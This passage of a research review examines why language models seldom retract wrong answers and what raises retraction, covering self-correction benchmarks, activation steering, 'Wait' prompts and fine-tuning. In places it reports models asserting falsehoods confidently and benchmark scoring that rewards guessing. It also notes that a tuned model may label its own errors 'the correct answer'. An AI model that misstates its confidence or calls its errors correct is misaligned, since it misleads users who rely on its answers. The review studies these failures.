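Once the model has written that phrase, its next tokens can depend on both "born in New York City" in the user's request and "born in Chicago" in its own reply. It can continue with "so she does not fit" by comparing the two phrases, without having to recall anything at the same time. Written steps help with classification for the same reason. This explanation also fits the accurate retractions that Llama produced under positive steering with "is", if those came from stating birthplaces.

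In the steered reply about the poet Giannina Braschi, the model wrote that she "is not the answer" before it gave her birthplace, so the written birthplace could not have contributed to that verdict. A verdict that comes first has to rely on the hidden states, which steering had set to "false" for right and wrong answers alike.

Allen-Zhu and Li call these weaknesses inherent to language models, which seems too strong for judging a proposed answer. In the snowballing and basketball tests, models rejected most of the false claims put to them, and GPT 5.4 gained little from longer reasoning. Models trained on ordinary text can therefore often compare a stored fact with a proposed one in a single step, at least when asked. But when a model has just answered "Hillary Clinton", nobody has asked it whether that answer is right. Writing out her birthplace helps partly by making the comparison easier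 and partly by bringing up a fact the model had no other reason to mention in the conversation.

### When the mistake is visible in the text

If a model needs the conflict to be in its context, it should object more readily to mistakes already visible there. Two cases support this, though neither involves a question like the one about Clinton.

In 2025, users found that asking a chatbot for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, could produce a long series of corrections. Tangermann quotes several examples in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, a news report for Futurism. Claude Sonnet 4 said that the emoji existed, produced a unicorn, and continued "Wait, no – that's a unicorn". It then produced a wave and rejected that too. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, went through dozens of emojis in one reply, interrupting itself as it went.

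Tangermann blames a tendency to please the user. In a post quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, the AI researcher Theia Vogel suggests a simpler starting point, that the models may believe the emoji exists because so many people do, or because so many other sea creatures have one. No seahorse emoji exists, so a model that tries to write one has to produce something else. Once the unicorn is in the text next to the word "seahorse", the model can detect the mismatch without recalling anything more about either.

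After rejecting the unicorn and the wave, Claude apologised for the confusion but still insisted that there was "definitely a seahorse emoji". It took back the wrong emojis but not the false belief that had caused them. People shared this handful of replies because they were strange, so the replies cannot show how often models object to their own output, but they do show that commercial models could do so repeatedly within a single reply.

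The other case comes from a controlled experiment in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 "explain how" questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. Unlike Yang and Jia, they applied the steering at every token. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards human body positions, it began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

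McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance and count it when a model openly starts again and improves on its previous attempt. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. The four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.

The model might have been detecting the interference in its hidden states, or just reading its own off-topic text. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies in which the model had recovered, and had the same model continue them with steering switched off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a restart, even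 without interference in the hidden states.

Hidden states still matter, since they are how the model represents what it has read. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features in Llama's hidden states that differed between matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas removing random features of similar strength did not reduce the rate of successful recoveries. The effect was modest and the features were a mixed group, so they do not amount to a dedicated error detector.

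The text of a correction also influenced what followed it. On a separate relevance score, steered continuations averaged 8.7 with nothing before them, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text in the context therefore explains about half of the total increase. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from processes it triggers inside the model.

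The model still left visible mistakes uncorrected most of the time. Even with steering off, it carried on from the prefilled text without an explicit restart in at least 86% of cases, although McKenzie and colleagues had taken that text from replies in which the model had previously recovered. A passage about body positions is also plainly out of place in an answer about probability, whereas "Hillary Clinton" fits a request for a politician, and no conflict appears in the text until the model writes where she was born.

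## Do models correct others' errors more readily than their own?

Models correct others' errors more readily than their own when researchers insert the errors, mostly into maths problems. Fourteen standard models corrected far more of these errors when they appeared in a user's message than in the model's own turn. There is much less evidence that this holds for mistakes a model made itself.

Comparing how models treat their own errors and others' could help explain why they fail to retract wrong answers. If a model rejects the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton" when a user suggests it, but not when it appears in the model's own turn, then the model knows enough to reject it and something about its own turn must prevent the correction. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged smaller models' answers more easily than their own, but the smaller models may have made more obvious mistakes.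 A fair comparison needs the same error in both the user's turn and the model's.

### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own output and in a user's message. In one version, the user asks "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the model has to continue from a prefilled "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a reply. Because the wording is identical, a model that corrects the error only in the user's message cannot be missing its own error through lack of knowledge.

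The test uses three sets of questions. The easiest has 286 trivial questions about sums, letters of the alphabet and which of two numbers is larger. The next has 1,313 school maths problems, each with a worked solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The last has 448 harder maths problems, with errors that language models had made in earlier research. Tsui measures accuracy as the share of replies that reach the right final answer, and defines the self-correction blind spot as

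blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 97.4% of the school maths problems correctly when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 0.328, so it gave about a third fewer right answers when the error was in its own turn.

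The table gives each pair of accuracies with the user's turn first. The last column averages the three sets, and the average for Llama 3.1 8B was calculated for this report from its published values.

| Model | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths | Average blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 standard models (average) | 91.0% / 49.9% | 88.1% / 18.3% | 62.0% / 20.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% / 13.6% | 65.2% / 1.9% | 18.1% / 2.0% | 89.6% |
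| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.2% / 69.2% | 88.4% / 32.8% | 38.2% / 8.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7% / 42.7% | 97.4% / 65.5% | 87.7% / 57.6% | 41.4% |

The gap also appears outside mathematics. Tsui gave four standard models two kinds of logic puzzle, neither of which tests recalled facts. Using faulty solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected from PaLM 2, Tsui found an average blind spot of 62.8%. In one kind of puzzle, the model must track objects as people swap them. Qwen3 14B solved 99.6% of these puzzles when the error was in the user's message and 9.6% when it was in the model's own turn.

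Models varied widely around the 64.5% average. On the trivial questions, five of the 14 models corrected more than 80% of the errors in their own turn, and Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6%. Another five corrected less than 14%.

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be large when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 0.889 on the harder maths problems, where its accuracies differ by only 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 has a lower blind spot of 0.572 on the trivial questions, although its accuracies there differ by 57 points.

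### Starting a reply and finishing one

Moving an error from the model's turn to the user's changes whose error it appears to be, but also how much the model has left to write. After "The answer is 3.", the model has finished its task and can stop, as Llama 3.1 8B did after about three quarters of its WIKIDATA answers. If the error is in the user's message, the model still has a whole reply to write, in which it can state the right answer.

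With thinking switched off, Qwen3 14B corrected 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own turn, 9.2% of those in school maths and 25.4% of those in the harder problems. A lack of knowledge would produce the opposite pattern. The model may instead be more likely to stop after a trivial error, because a one-line answer leaves less to add than a long solution. This explanation does not fit every model, since some corrected the trivial errors most often.

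Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the turn, and so does not claim that models recognise who wrote an error. A test could separate the two by leaving the error in one of the model's earlier turns and having the user ask the model to continue. The error would still be the model's, but the model would be starting a new reply.

A model can also answer "2" without noticing that the user wrote "3". Tsui asked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to record whether the model admitted the mistake, but the blind spot is calculated only from whether the final answer is right. There are signs that models did notice errors in the user's message. In school maths, their replies contained 180% more words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" than their continuations of the same errors. In the harder problems, they contained 74% more. These words also appear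 in ordinary explanations, so they are only rough evidence.

Tsui's measure can also miss retractions. A model that writes "Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago, so she does not fit" and stops there has retracted its answer, but the measure would count this as a failure because the model gave no right answer. The 64.5% figure is therefore not the rate at which models fail to retract.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* showed that models do not reliably correct users either. In that study, the user's error was incidental to a task the user wanted done, whereas in Tsui's test the error was an answer to the question the model had to address.

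### Errors that models made themselves

Researchers can insert the same error into a model's own answer or a user's message and compare how often the model corrects it, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes. Tsui therefore took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B then reached the right answer for 10.8% of its factual errors (about 14 of 130), and Qwen2.5 7B for 5.3% (about 4 of 76). On maths problems, the rates ranged from 4.3% to 9.9%.

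These rates are far below those for inserted errors. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of the school maths problems when the inserted error was in the user's message. Part of the difference arises because some of the natural errors came from harder problems. Without its two hardest problem sets, one collection's rates rose from 6–10% to 10–13%.

Tsui describes the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have had it and not used it. The blind-spot formula is uninformative for this set of errors, because Tsui selected only errors that the models had not corrected in their own turn. The formula would therefore give 1 for any model that corrected even one error in the user's message.

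Selecting failures also makes the role's effect hard to measure. A model that fails on one wording of a question will sometimes succeed on another, whoever appears to have made the mistake. If Llama were asked the bare question again and got 10% of the answers right, the change of role would not be needed to explain the result. Tsui's figures show that the model had some unused knowledge, but not that the error's position kept the model from using it.

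Yang and Jia's dataset would allow a better test, because its wrong answers are the model's own and the model can refute them. A researcher could put the same answers in the user's message as suggestions and count how many the model rejects. Adding correct suggestions would show whether the model distinguishes wrong suggestions from correct ones or just disagrees more with users.

### Models that correct themselves in mid-solution

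Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. A different model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered a number, an operation or a key phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text in the same turn. As in Tsui's test, a model succeeded if it reached the right final answer.

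In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5, but Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem "states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and redid the calculation. In other cases, the error was corrected without comment.

On school maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 43.1% of the altered openings and Qwen2.5 72B from 41.8%. Without the alterations, both solved about 95% of the problems. Three smaller standard models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, reached the right answer in 9% to 12% of cases with altered openings, compared with about 90% without them.

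Tsui tested the same two large models as Silver and colleagues on school maths with errors in the models' own turn, and got fairly similar results. Llama 3.3 70B got 27.5% right, fewer than in Silver and colleagues' test, while Qwen2.5 72B got 58.0%, which is more. The papers differ mainly in what they compare these figures with. Silver and colleagues emphasise that models correct a fair share of errors without being asked, whereas Tsui emphasises that they correct many more when the errors are in the user's message. A model can therefore correct itself fairly often and still have a large blind spot. The blind spot published for Llama 3.3 70B implies that it got about 88% right when the errors were in the user's message.

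Neither result transfers easily to factual answers. The right overtime rate appears in Eliza's problem, so the model only has to reread the question to find the conflict. The solution is also unfinished, so the model has more to write. The answer "Hillary Clinton" may already be complete, and the conversation doesn't mention Chicago.

Silver and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which model had written the rest of the opening. Each model continued from altered openings, some its own and some another model's, all placed in its own turn. For the five standard models, success rates on school maths with the two kinds of opening differed by at most about four percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. Only QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model, did much better with its own openings.

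This suggests that, for standard models, the turn a text appears in matters more than who wrote it. However, Llama 3.1 405B had inserted the error in both cases. Silver and colleagues warn that such errors may look out of place to the model and be artificially easy to correct. The same concern applies to the inserted errors in Tsui's school maths problems.

### Does a model treat prefilled words as its own?

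Models sometimes deny that they meant to write a word that appears in their own turn. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study of Claude models, Lindsey (2026) showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then forced an unrelated answer such as "bread" into the model's turn. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say this, the model typically replied that the word was an accident.

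Lindsey then reran the conversation, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states while it was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason for thinking of bread. A vector for another word did not have the same effect, nor did the "bread" vector when added only after the forced answer. The model's reply therefore depended partly on whether its earlier hidden states fitted the word.

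When a model produces "Hillary Clinton" itself, its earlier hidden states have led to her name. If a researcher inserts an unrelated answer, the model might reject it more readily than a mistake of its own, because its hidden states were not leading to that answer. Experiments that use prefilled answers could therefore make models look better at correcting themselves than they are. The problem should be smaller for Yang and Jia's wrong answers, which each model had produced on another occasion, than for errors written by GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.1 405B.

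The connection to retraction is indirect because the user asked Claude, in a separate turn, whether it had meant to say the word, not whether the word was right. A model could say that it didn't mean to give a correct answer, or that it did mean to give a wrong one. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

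A multi-turn experiment gives better evidence that it matters whether the answer is the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. (The study in which Gemma 3 27B checked its trivia answers is a separate one.) In a second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and invited it to choose again. Some prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model and stated that model's accuracy.

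Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first choice and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it received advice that contradicted its choice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. With no advice, it never changed an answer that it could see. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though this gave it no new information.

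The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden. So seeing the first answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer appeared to be its own.

The researchers also checked whether Gemma was just copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 74.5% of these substituted errors but only 8.8% of its right answers. Its final answers therefore still depended on the question, although it kept about a quarter of the errors.

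These results address part of the objection to Tsui's design. Gemma gave its second answer in a new turn, so it could not avoid a correction by stopping, and it still favoured its own answer. But the user had invited it to reconsider, and it could choose "a" after "b" without admitting an error, so the task required less than a spontaneous retraction would. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias on the latitude questions, which suggests that it is not unique to Gemma.

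The same experiment helps to explain why models that rarely retract an answer can give way when a user objects. Gemma strongly favoured its own answers, but it also gave too much weight to disagreement. When it could not see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence in that answer 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

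### A direction for the speaker's role

Tsui looked for the difference between the two turns in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each school maths problem, the calculation takes the hidden state at the last token of the error in both versions and averages the differences:

d = average of (hidden state in the model's turn − hidden state in the user's turn)

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onwards, the versions of d from the three question sets pointed in more similar directions than chance would produce, so d does not depend only on the content of one set.

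To test whether the direction influences correction, Tsui steered the models while the error was in their own turn. The experiment changed the hidden state h at the last token of the error, in layer 13 only:

new h = h − αd

This makes the state more like one that follows an error in the user's message. The table shows the share of correct final answers at α = 3. Tsui also tested a random direction of the same size, a control that Yang and Jia's belief-steering experiment lacked.

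| Model | Questions | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harder maths | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School maths | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
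| Qwen2.5 7B | Harder maths | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Steering along the role direction beat steering along the random direction in every row except Qwen's trivial questions. In the other five rows, it closed between 15% and 71% of the gap between the model's turn and the user's. This is good evidence that the role direction affects correction, especially on the harder maths problems, because Tsui had calculated it from a different set. On maths problems, a model also has to work out the right answer after abandoning the wrong one. The trivial questions need less of this, because half of them ask for the larger or smaller of two numbers, and rejecting the wrong number leaves the right one.

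Stronger steering had mixed effects. With α at 5, Qwen's accuracy on school maths rose to 60.8%, but Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%. At this strength, Llama sometimes wrote the label that opens a new model turn before it corrected the error, as if its own text had become a user's message. Even the random direction sometimes did harm, cutting Llama's corrections on the trivial questions from 13.6% to zero.

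Tsui also found that the word "Wait", a cue covered in the next section, barely moves the hidden state along the role direction. Yet the cue prompts many corrections, so a model can correct itself without the shift in role.

Every item in these tests contains an error, so the tests cannot measure how often role steering would make a model abandon a right answer. Belief steering made models retract most of their right answers, and role steering might do the same.

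The role direction may overlap with the belief direction, but Tsui compared it only with random directions and the effect of "Wait". Comparing the two would be fairly simple because Yang and Jia used the same two models, also steered at the end of the answer, and included layer 13 in both models. A researcher could measure the angle between the directions, then compare the belief scores for "Hillary Clinton" in the user's turn and in the model's turn.

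If the wrong answer's score is higher in the model's turn than in the user's, the model treats the answer as true partly because it appears to be its own. Gemma's extra confidence in answers it could see suggests this. But if the score is the same in both turns and the model still rejects the answer more often in the user's turn, the role must affect whether the model acts on its assessment, not the assessment itself. That would support the explanation Yang and Jia reject, that the model detects its error but does not acknowledge it.

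## What makes a model retract more, and what does it cost?

A little training can make a model retract most of its wrong answers. By fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on fewer than 2,000 examples, Yang and Jia raised the share of wrong answers it retracted on WIKIDATA from 26% to 85%. But the tuned model also retracted 142 of 601 correct answers, compared with 17 before. Adding the word "Wait" after an answer, or steering only the answers that look wrong, also leads to many more corrections. In every test that included correct answers, these methods made the model retract more of those too.

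### Do models learn not to retract?

Chat models may seldom retract because their training contains few examples of anyone doing so. Tsui counted seven words and phrases that often introduce a correction ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in eight public post-training datasets. Developers use such datasets to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In five datasets of ordinary example replies, the median example contained none of these words or phrases, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets of reasoning traces, the long working written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

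Text from the internet probably has the same gap. In a part of *Physics of Language Models* on learning from mistakes, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that people who notice an error in an article they are writing delete it. Readers see neither the error nor the correction.

Tsui's counts are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies, so the difference between the datasets looks larger than it is. "But" and "However" also appear in plenty of text that corrects nothing. One small reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1, also had a median of zero.

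The counts show only a correlation. Some public datasets lack correction words and many chat models rarely correct themselves, but developers seldom publish their training data, so it is hard to tell whether those models learned from data like this. Olmo2 7B is an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI assembled one of the five ordinary datasets, a version of its Tulu 3 mixture, for Olmo2. Olmo2 7B rarely retracted its wrong answers, which fits Tsui's explanation, but one model can't establish a cause.

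### Does scoring reward confident answers?

Developers may also discourage retraction through the tests they use to compare models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of these tests reward guessing. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

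Kalai and colleagues' argument about declining to answer extends to retraction if a grader treats a retracted answer as no answer. A model that takes back the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton" without naming anyone else scores zero, the same as if it had kept the answer. If it takes back a correct name, it loses a point. A retraction therefore raises the score only when the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

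Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should say that it doesn't know. The same rule would reward it for taking back an answer once its confidence fell below 90%. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, adds that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys a model's calibration.

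This argument is theoretical. To show that scoring affects retraction, someone would have to train the same model under both scoring rules and count its retractions. Scoring also can't explain why the standard models in Tsui's test differed so widely, since their developers presumably compete on much the same benchmarks.

### Adding "Wait"

The simplest way to get more corrections is to add "Wait" after an error in the model's own turn, which requires no training. Tsui did this with standard models, so that a model had to continue from "The answer is 3. Wait". He chose the word because reasoning models often begin with it when they continue from an error. QwQ 32B did so in 73% of the school maths problems. The table shows the average share of right final answers from the 14 models.

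| Text added after the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| None, with the error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. On the trivial questions, models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the error was in the user's message.

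The word "Wait" hardly changes how the model represents the speaker's role. Tsui found that it moved the hidden state along the role direction only as far as steering at a strength of 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.01 in Qwen2.5 7B. The steering results above used a strength of 3. Tsui suggests that "Wait" works through associations from pretraining, where the word often comes before a second look at something.

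If that is right, "Wait" might also lead a model to look for faults in a correct answer. Tsui's test contains only errors, so it cannot show how often this happens. Adding "Wait" to correct answers would be an easy way to check whether it helps models find mistakes or just makes them object.

"Wait" hints at a problem, but like any added word, it also keeps the model from stopping. Tsui did not test a neutral word. Yang and Jia tested the neutral word "is", which helped only Llama, and only on WIKIDATA. So making a model continue is probably not enough in general, and the hint probably matters too. But Yang and Jia used factual questions and Tsui used mostly mathematics, so a fair comparison would test both words on the same questions.

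If a model corrects an answer after a program inserts "Wait", the correction is not spontaneous, because the inserted word in effect prompts the model to check again. The program would also have to add the word to every answer or have some way to identify which ones need it.

### Training on mistakes and corrections

Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the kind of examples that ordinary post-training lacks, using 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, the dataset with a median of 30 correction words. Tsui used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the share of correct final answers before and after training.

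| Questions | Error in model's turn | Error in user's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| School maths | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| Harder maths | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, partly because the tuned model became worse at correcting users' errors on the two easier sets. The improvement is still large if we compare the tuned model's accuracy on its own turn with the original model's accuracy on the user's turn, which gives a blind spot of 0.22 on the trivial questions and 0.44 in school maths.

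More than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. The experiment is causal evidence that adding such traces increases correction, but weaker evidence that their absence caused the model's failure to correct itself, because training can add a habit regardless of why it was missing.

Ye and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training models from scratch on maths problems written by a program. Each step of a solution names a quantity and calculates it. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. For some models, the program inserted such false starts into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and a valid step. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the training data with mistakes contained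 fewer problems.

On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training to 94% when each step in the training text had a 50% chance of beginning with a false start. Training on these mistakes only slightly increased how often the models made them. With a 20% chance of a false start, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a valid step was still the most likely continuation and the models usually wrote one. At 50%, they went back two to four times per problem.

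Even in the models trained on error-free solutions, some mistakes could be detected from the hidden states. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to read from these states whether the model could calculate a given quantity yet. The probe detected about 60% of the model's mistakes just after the model had named the quantity. They then had a program delete each step that the probe flagged and let the model try again, but accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Detecting a mistake did not give the model a better next step, but retraction doesn't require one, so it may be easier to teach than self-correction.

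Ye and colleagues report that the effect of correction training depends on when it happens. When they took models trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on corrections with LoRA, accuracy did not improve significantly, and it fell when few weights were trainable. Full fine-tuning improved accuracy, but needed about as much training as starting from scratch.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's success with LoRA on 5,306 examples. A likely reason is that Llama's training data already included people correcting themselves, in sources such as forum posts and transcripts, whereas the training data for the models built by Ye and colleagues contained no corrections. LoRA may be enough to bring out a habit the model already has, but not to create one. The effect of "Wait" on models without extra training is consistent with this.

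In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model to propose a solution and then verify it in the same reply, without a request from the user. If the solution fails the check, the model tries again; otherwise it stops. Their method, SPOC, fine-tunes the model on synthetic examples of this pattern and then uses reinforcement learning. They report substantial gains on difficult maths problems, but they did not test factual recall.

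### Training a model to judge its answers

Yang and Jia trained their models to retract factual answers, without requiring a correct replacement. They took the training half of each continuation dataset, added "is the correct answer." after the right answers and "is not the correct answer." after the wrong ones, and fine-tuned each model on the result with LoRA. The table shows how many answers each model retracted in the test half before and after training. The counts are inferred from the published ratios and dataset sizes.

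| Model | Questions | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 155 → 508 of 601 | 17 → 142 of 601 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 61 → 373 of 413 | 18 → 42 of 413 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 60 → 425 of 536 | 8 → 84 of 536 |
| Olmo2 7B | WIKIDATA | 83 → 533 of 630 | 1 → 68 of 630 |

All three models learned to retract most of their wrong answers while still distinguishing them from correct ones. This is much better than negative steering, which made the models retract wrong and correct answers about equally often.

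Training seems to change the model's assessment of its answers, not just its choice of words. Yang and Jia applied their original belief probes, without retraining them, to the tuned models. The probe scores tracked whether answers were correct more closely than they had before training. When the original belief vector was used to steer the tuned Llama towards "false", the model retracted every wrong WIKIDATA answer and all but three of the correct ones. Steering towards "true" cut its recall from 85% to 28%, close to its level before training.

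This fits the idea that Llama's hidden states already contained information about its errors, but that this information had too little influence on retraction. The tuned model apparently uses more of it. After answering "Hillary Clinton", its hidden state would now look more like the state after a false answer. Because that state is usually linked to retraction, the model would be more likely to retract the answer.

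Like the correctness probe, the tuned model could also have learned to distinguish names in the reference data from names it would produce itself, which would explain some of the improvement. In real use, it produces every answer, so it might retract more correct answers than the test suggests. Scoring the model's own correct answers separately would settle this.

The test questions also had the same form as the training questions. Yang and Jia trained and tested on WIKIDATA, then separately trained and tested on CELEBRITY. They do not report how a model trained on birthplaces handles questions about parents, medicine or law. Tsui's model improved on mathematics after training on other subjects, which gives some reason for optimism, but its training text was far more varied than Yang and Jia's.

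Yang and Jia trained the model on its whole reply, including the wrong names, which may have made it more likely to give wrong answers before rejecting them. This possible side effect needs checking. Ye and colleagues found little harm of this kind, but their program chose mistakes at random, while Yang and Jia used wrong names that the model already tended to give.

The other side effect is that the tuned model presumably wrote "is the correct answer" after most of the 93 wrong WIKIDATA answers it did not retract, because it has learned to end each answer with a verdict. The original Llama usually stopped after the name. A user may well trust an error more when the model has called it correct.

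### Steering only the answers that look wrong

Yang and Jia also increased retraction without changing the model's weights. Their method, conditional steering, uses the separate correctness probe described earlier, which classified 81.9% of Llama's answers correctly. A program steers the model towards "false" if the probe classifies an answer as wrong, and towards "true" if it classifies the answer as right. Llama's recall on WIKIDATA rose to 0.74 with a precision of 0.81, which works out to retracting 446 of 601 wrong answers and 108 of 601 correct ones.

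The probe's accuracy almost completely explains these figures. If the probe is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, about 82% of wrong answers and 18% of correct ones would receive negative steering. Under that steering, Llama retracts 93% of wrong answers and 87% of correct ones. It would therefore retract about 76% of all wrong answers (the recall) and about 16% of all correct ones. The actual recall was 74%, and Llama retracted 18% of correct answers.

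So the probe makes nearly all the decisions, and steering gets the model to state them. A program could use the same probe to print a warning beside the answer, but with steering the model often explains the problem, for example by giving the person's birthplace, which the user can check. However, the method needs access to the hidden states, and Yang and Jia tested the probe on the same kind of answers as those it was trained on. Like their fine-tuning, the probe may do worse on other questions.

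### When are more retractions worth the cost?

The best method depends on how often the model is wrong, because precision falls as errors become rarer. The next table compares several methods on Llama's 601 wrong and 601 correct WIKIDATA answers. The last column shows what precision would be if only one answer in ten were wrong and the retraction rates for wrong and correct answers stayed the same.

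| Method | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted | Extra correct answers retracted per 100 extra wrong ones | Precision if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 17 | – | 50% |
| Asking "Can you name a…?" | 277 | 31 | 11 | 50% |
| Adding "is" | 345 | 73 | 29 | 34% |
| Conditional steering | 446 | 108 | 31 | 31% |
| Fine-tuning | 508 | 142 | 35 | 28% |
| Negative steering of every answer | 557 | 523 | 126 | 11% |

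Fine-tuning makes a model retract more of its wrong answers than any other method that still distinguishes well between right and wrong answers. But if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the tuned model would retract about 85 of those and 213 of the 900 correct ones. Roughly seven in ten of its retractions would be mistaken, and users might learn to ignore them.

Changing the question to "Can you name a…?" does the least harm per error retracted. But it raises recall only to 46%, and its effect may be limited to this model and these questions.

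Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on what each mistake costs. Let B be the benefit of retracting a wrong answer and C the cost of retracting a correct one. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, e the rise in the share of wrong answers retracted, and f the rise in the share of correct answers retracted. A method does more good than harm if

w × e × B > (1 − w) × f × C

For fine-tuning, e is 0.587 and f is 0.208. If half the answers are wrong, the method has a net benefit when B is more than about a third of C. If a tenth are wrong, B has to be more than three times C.

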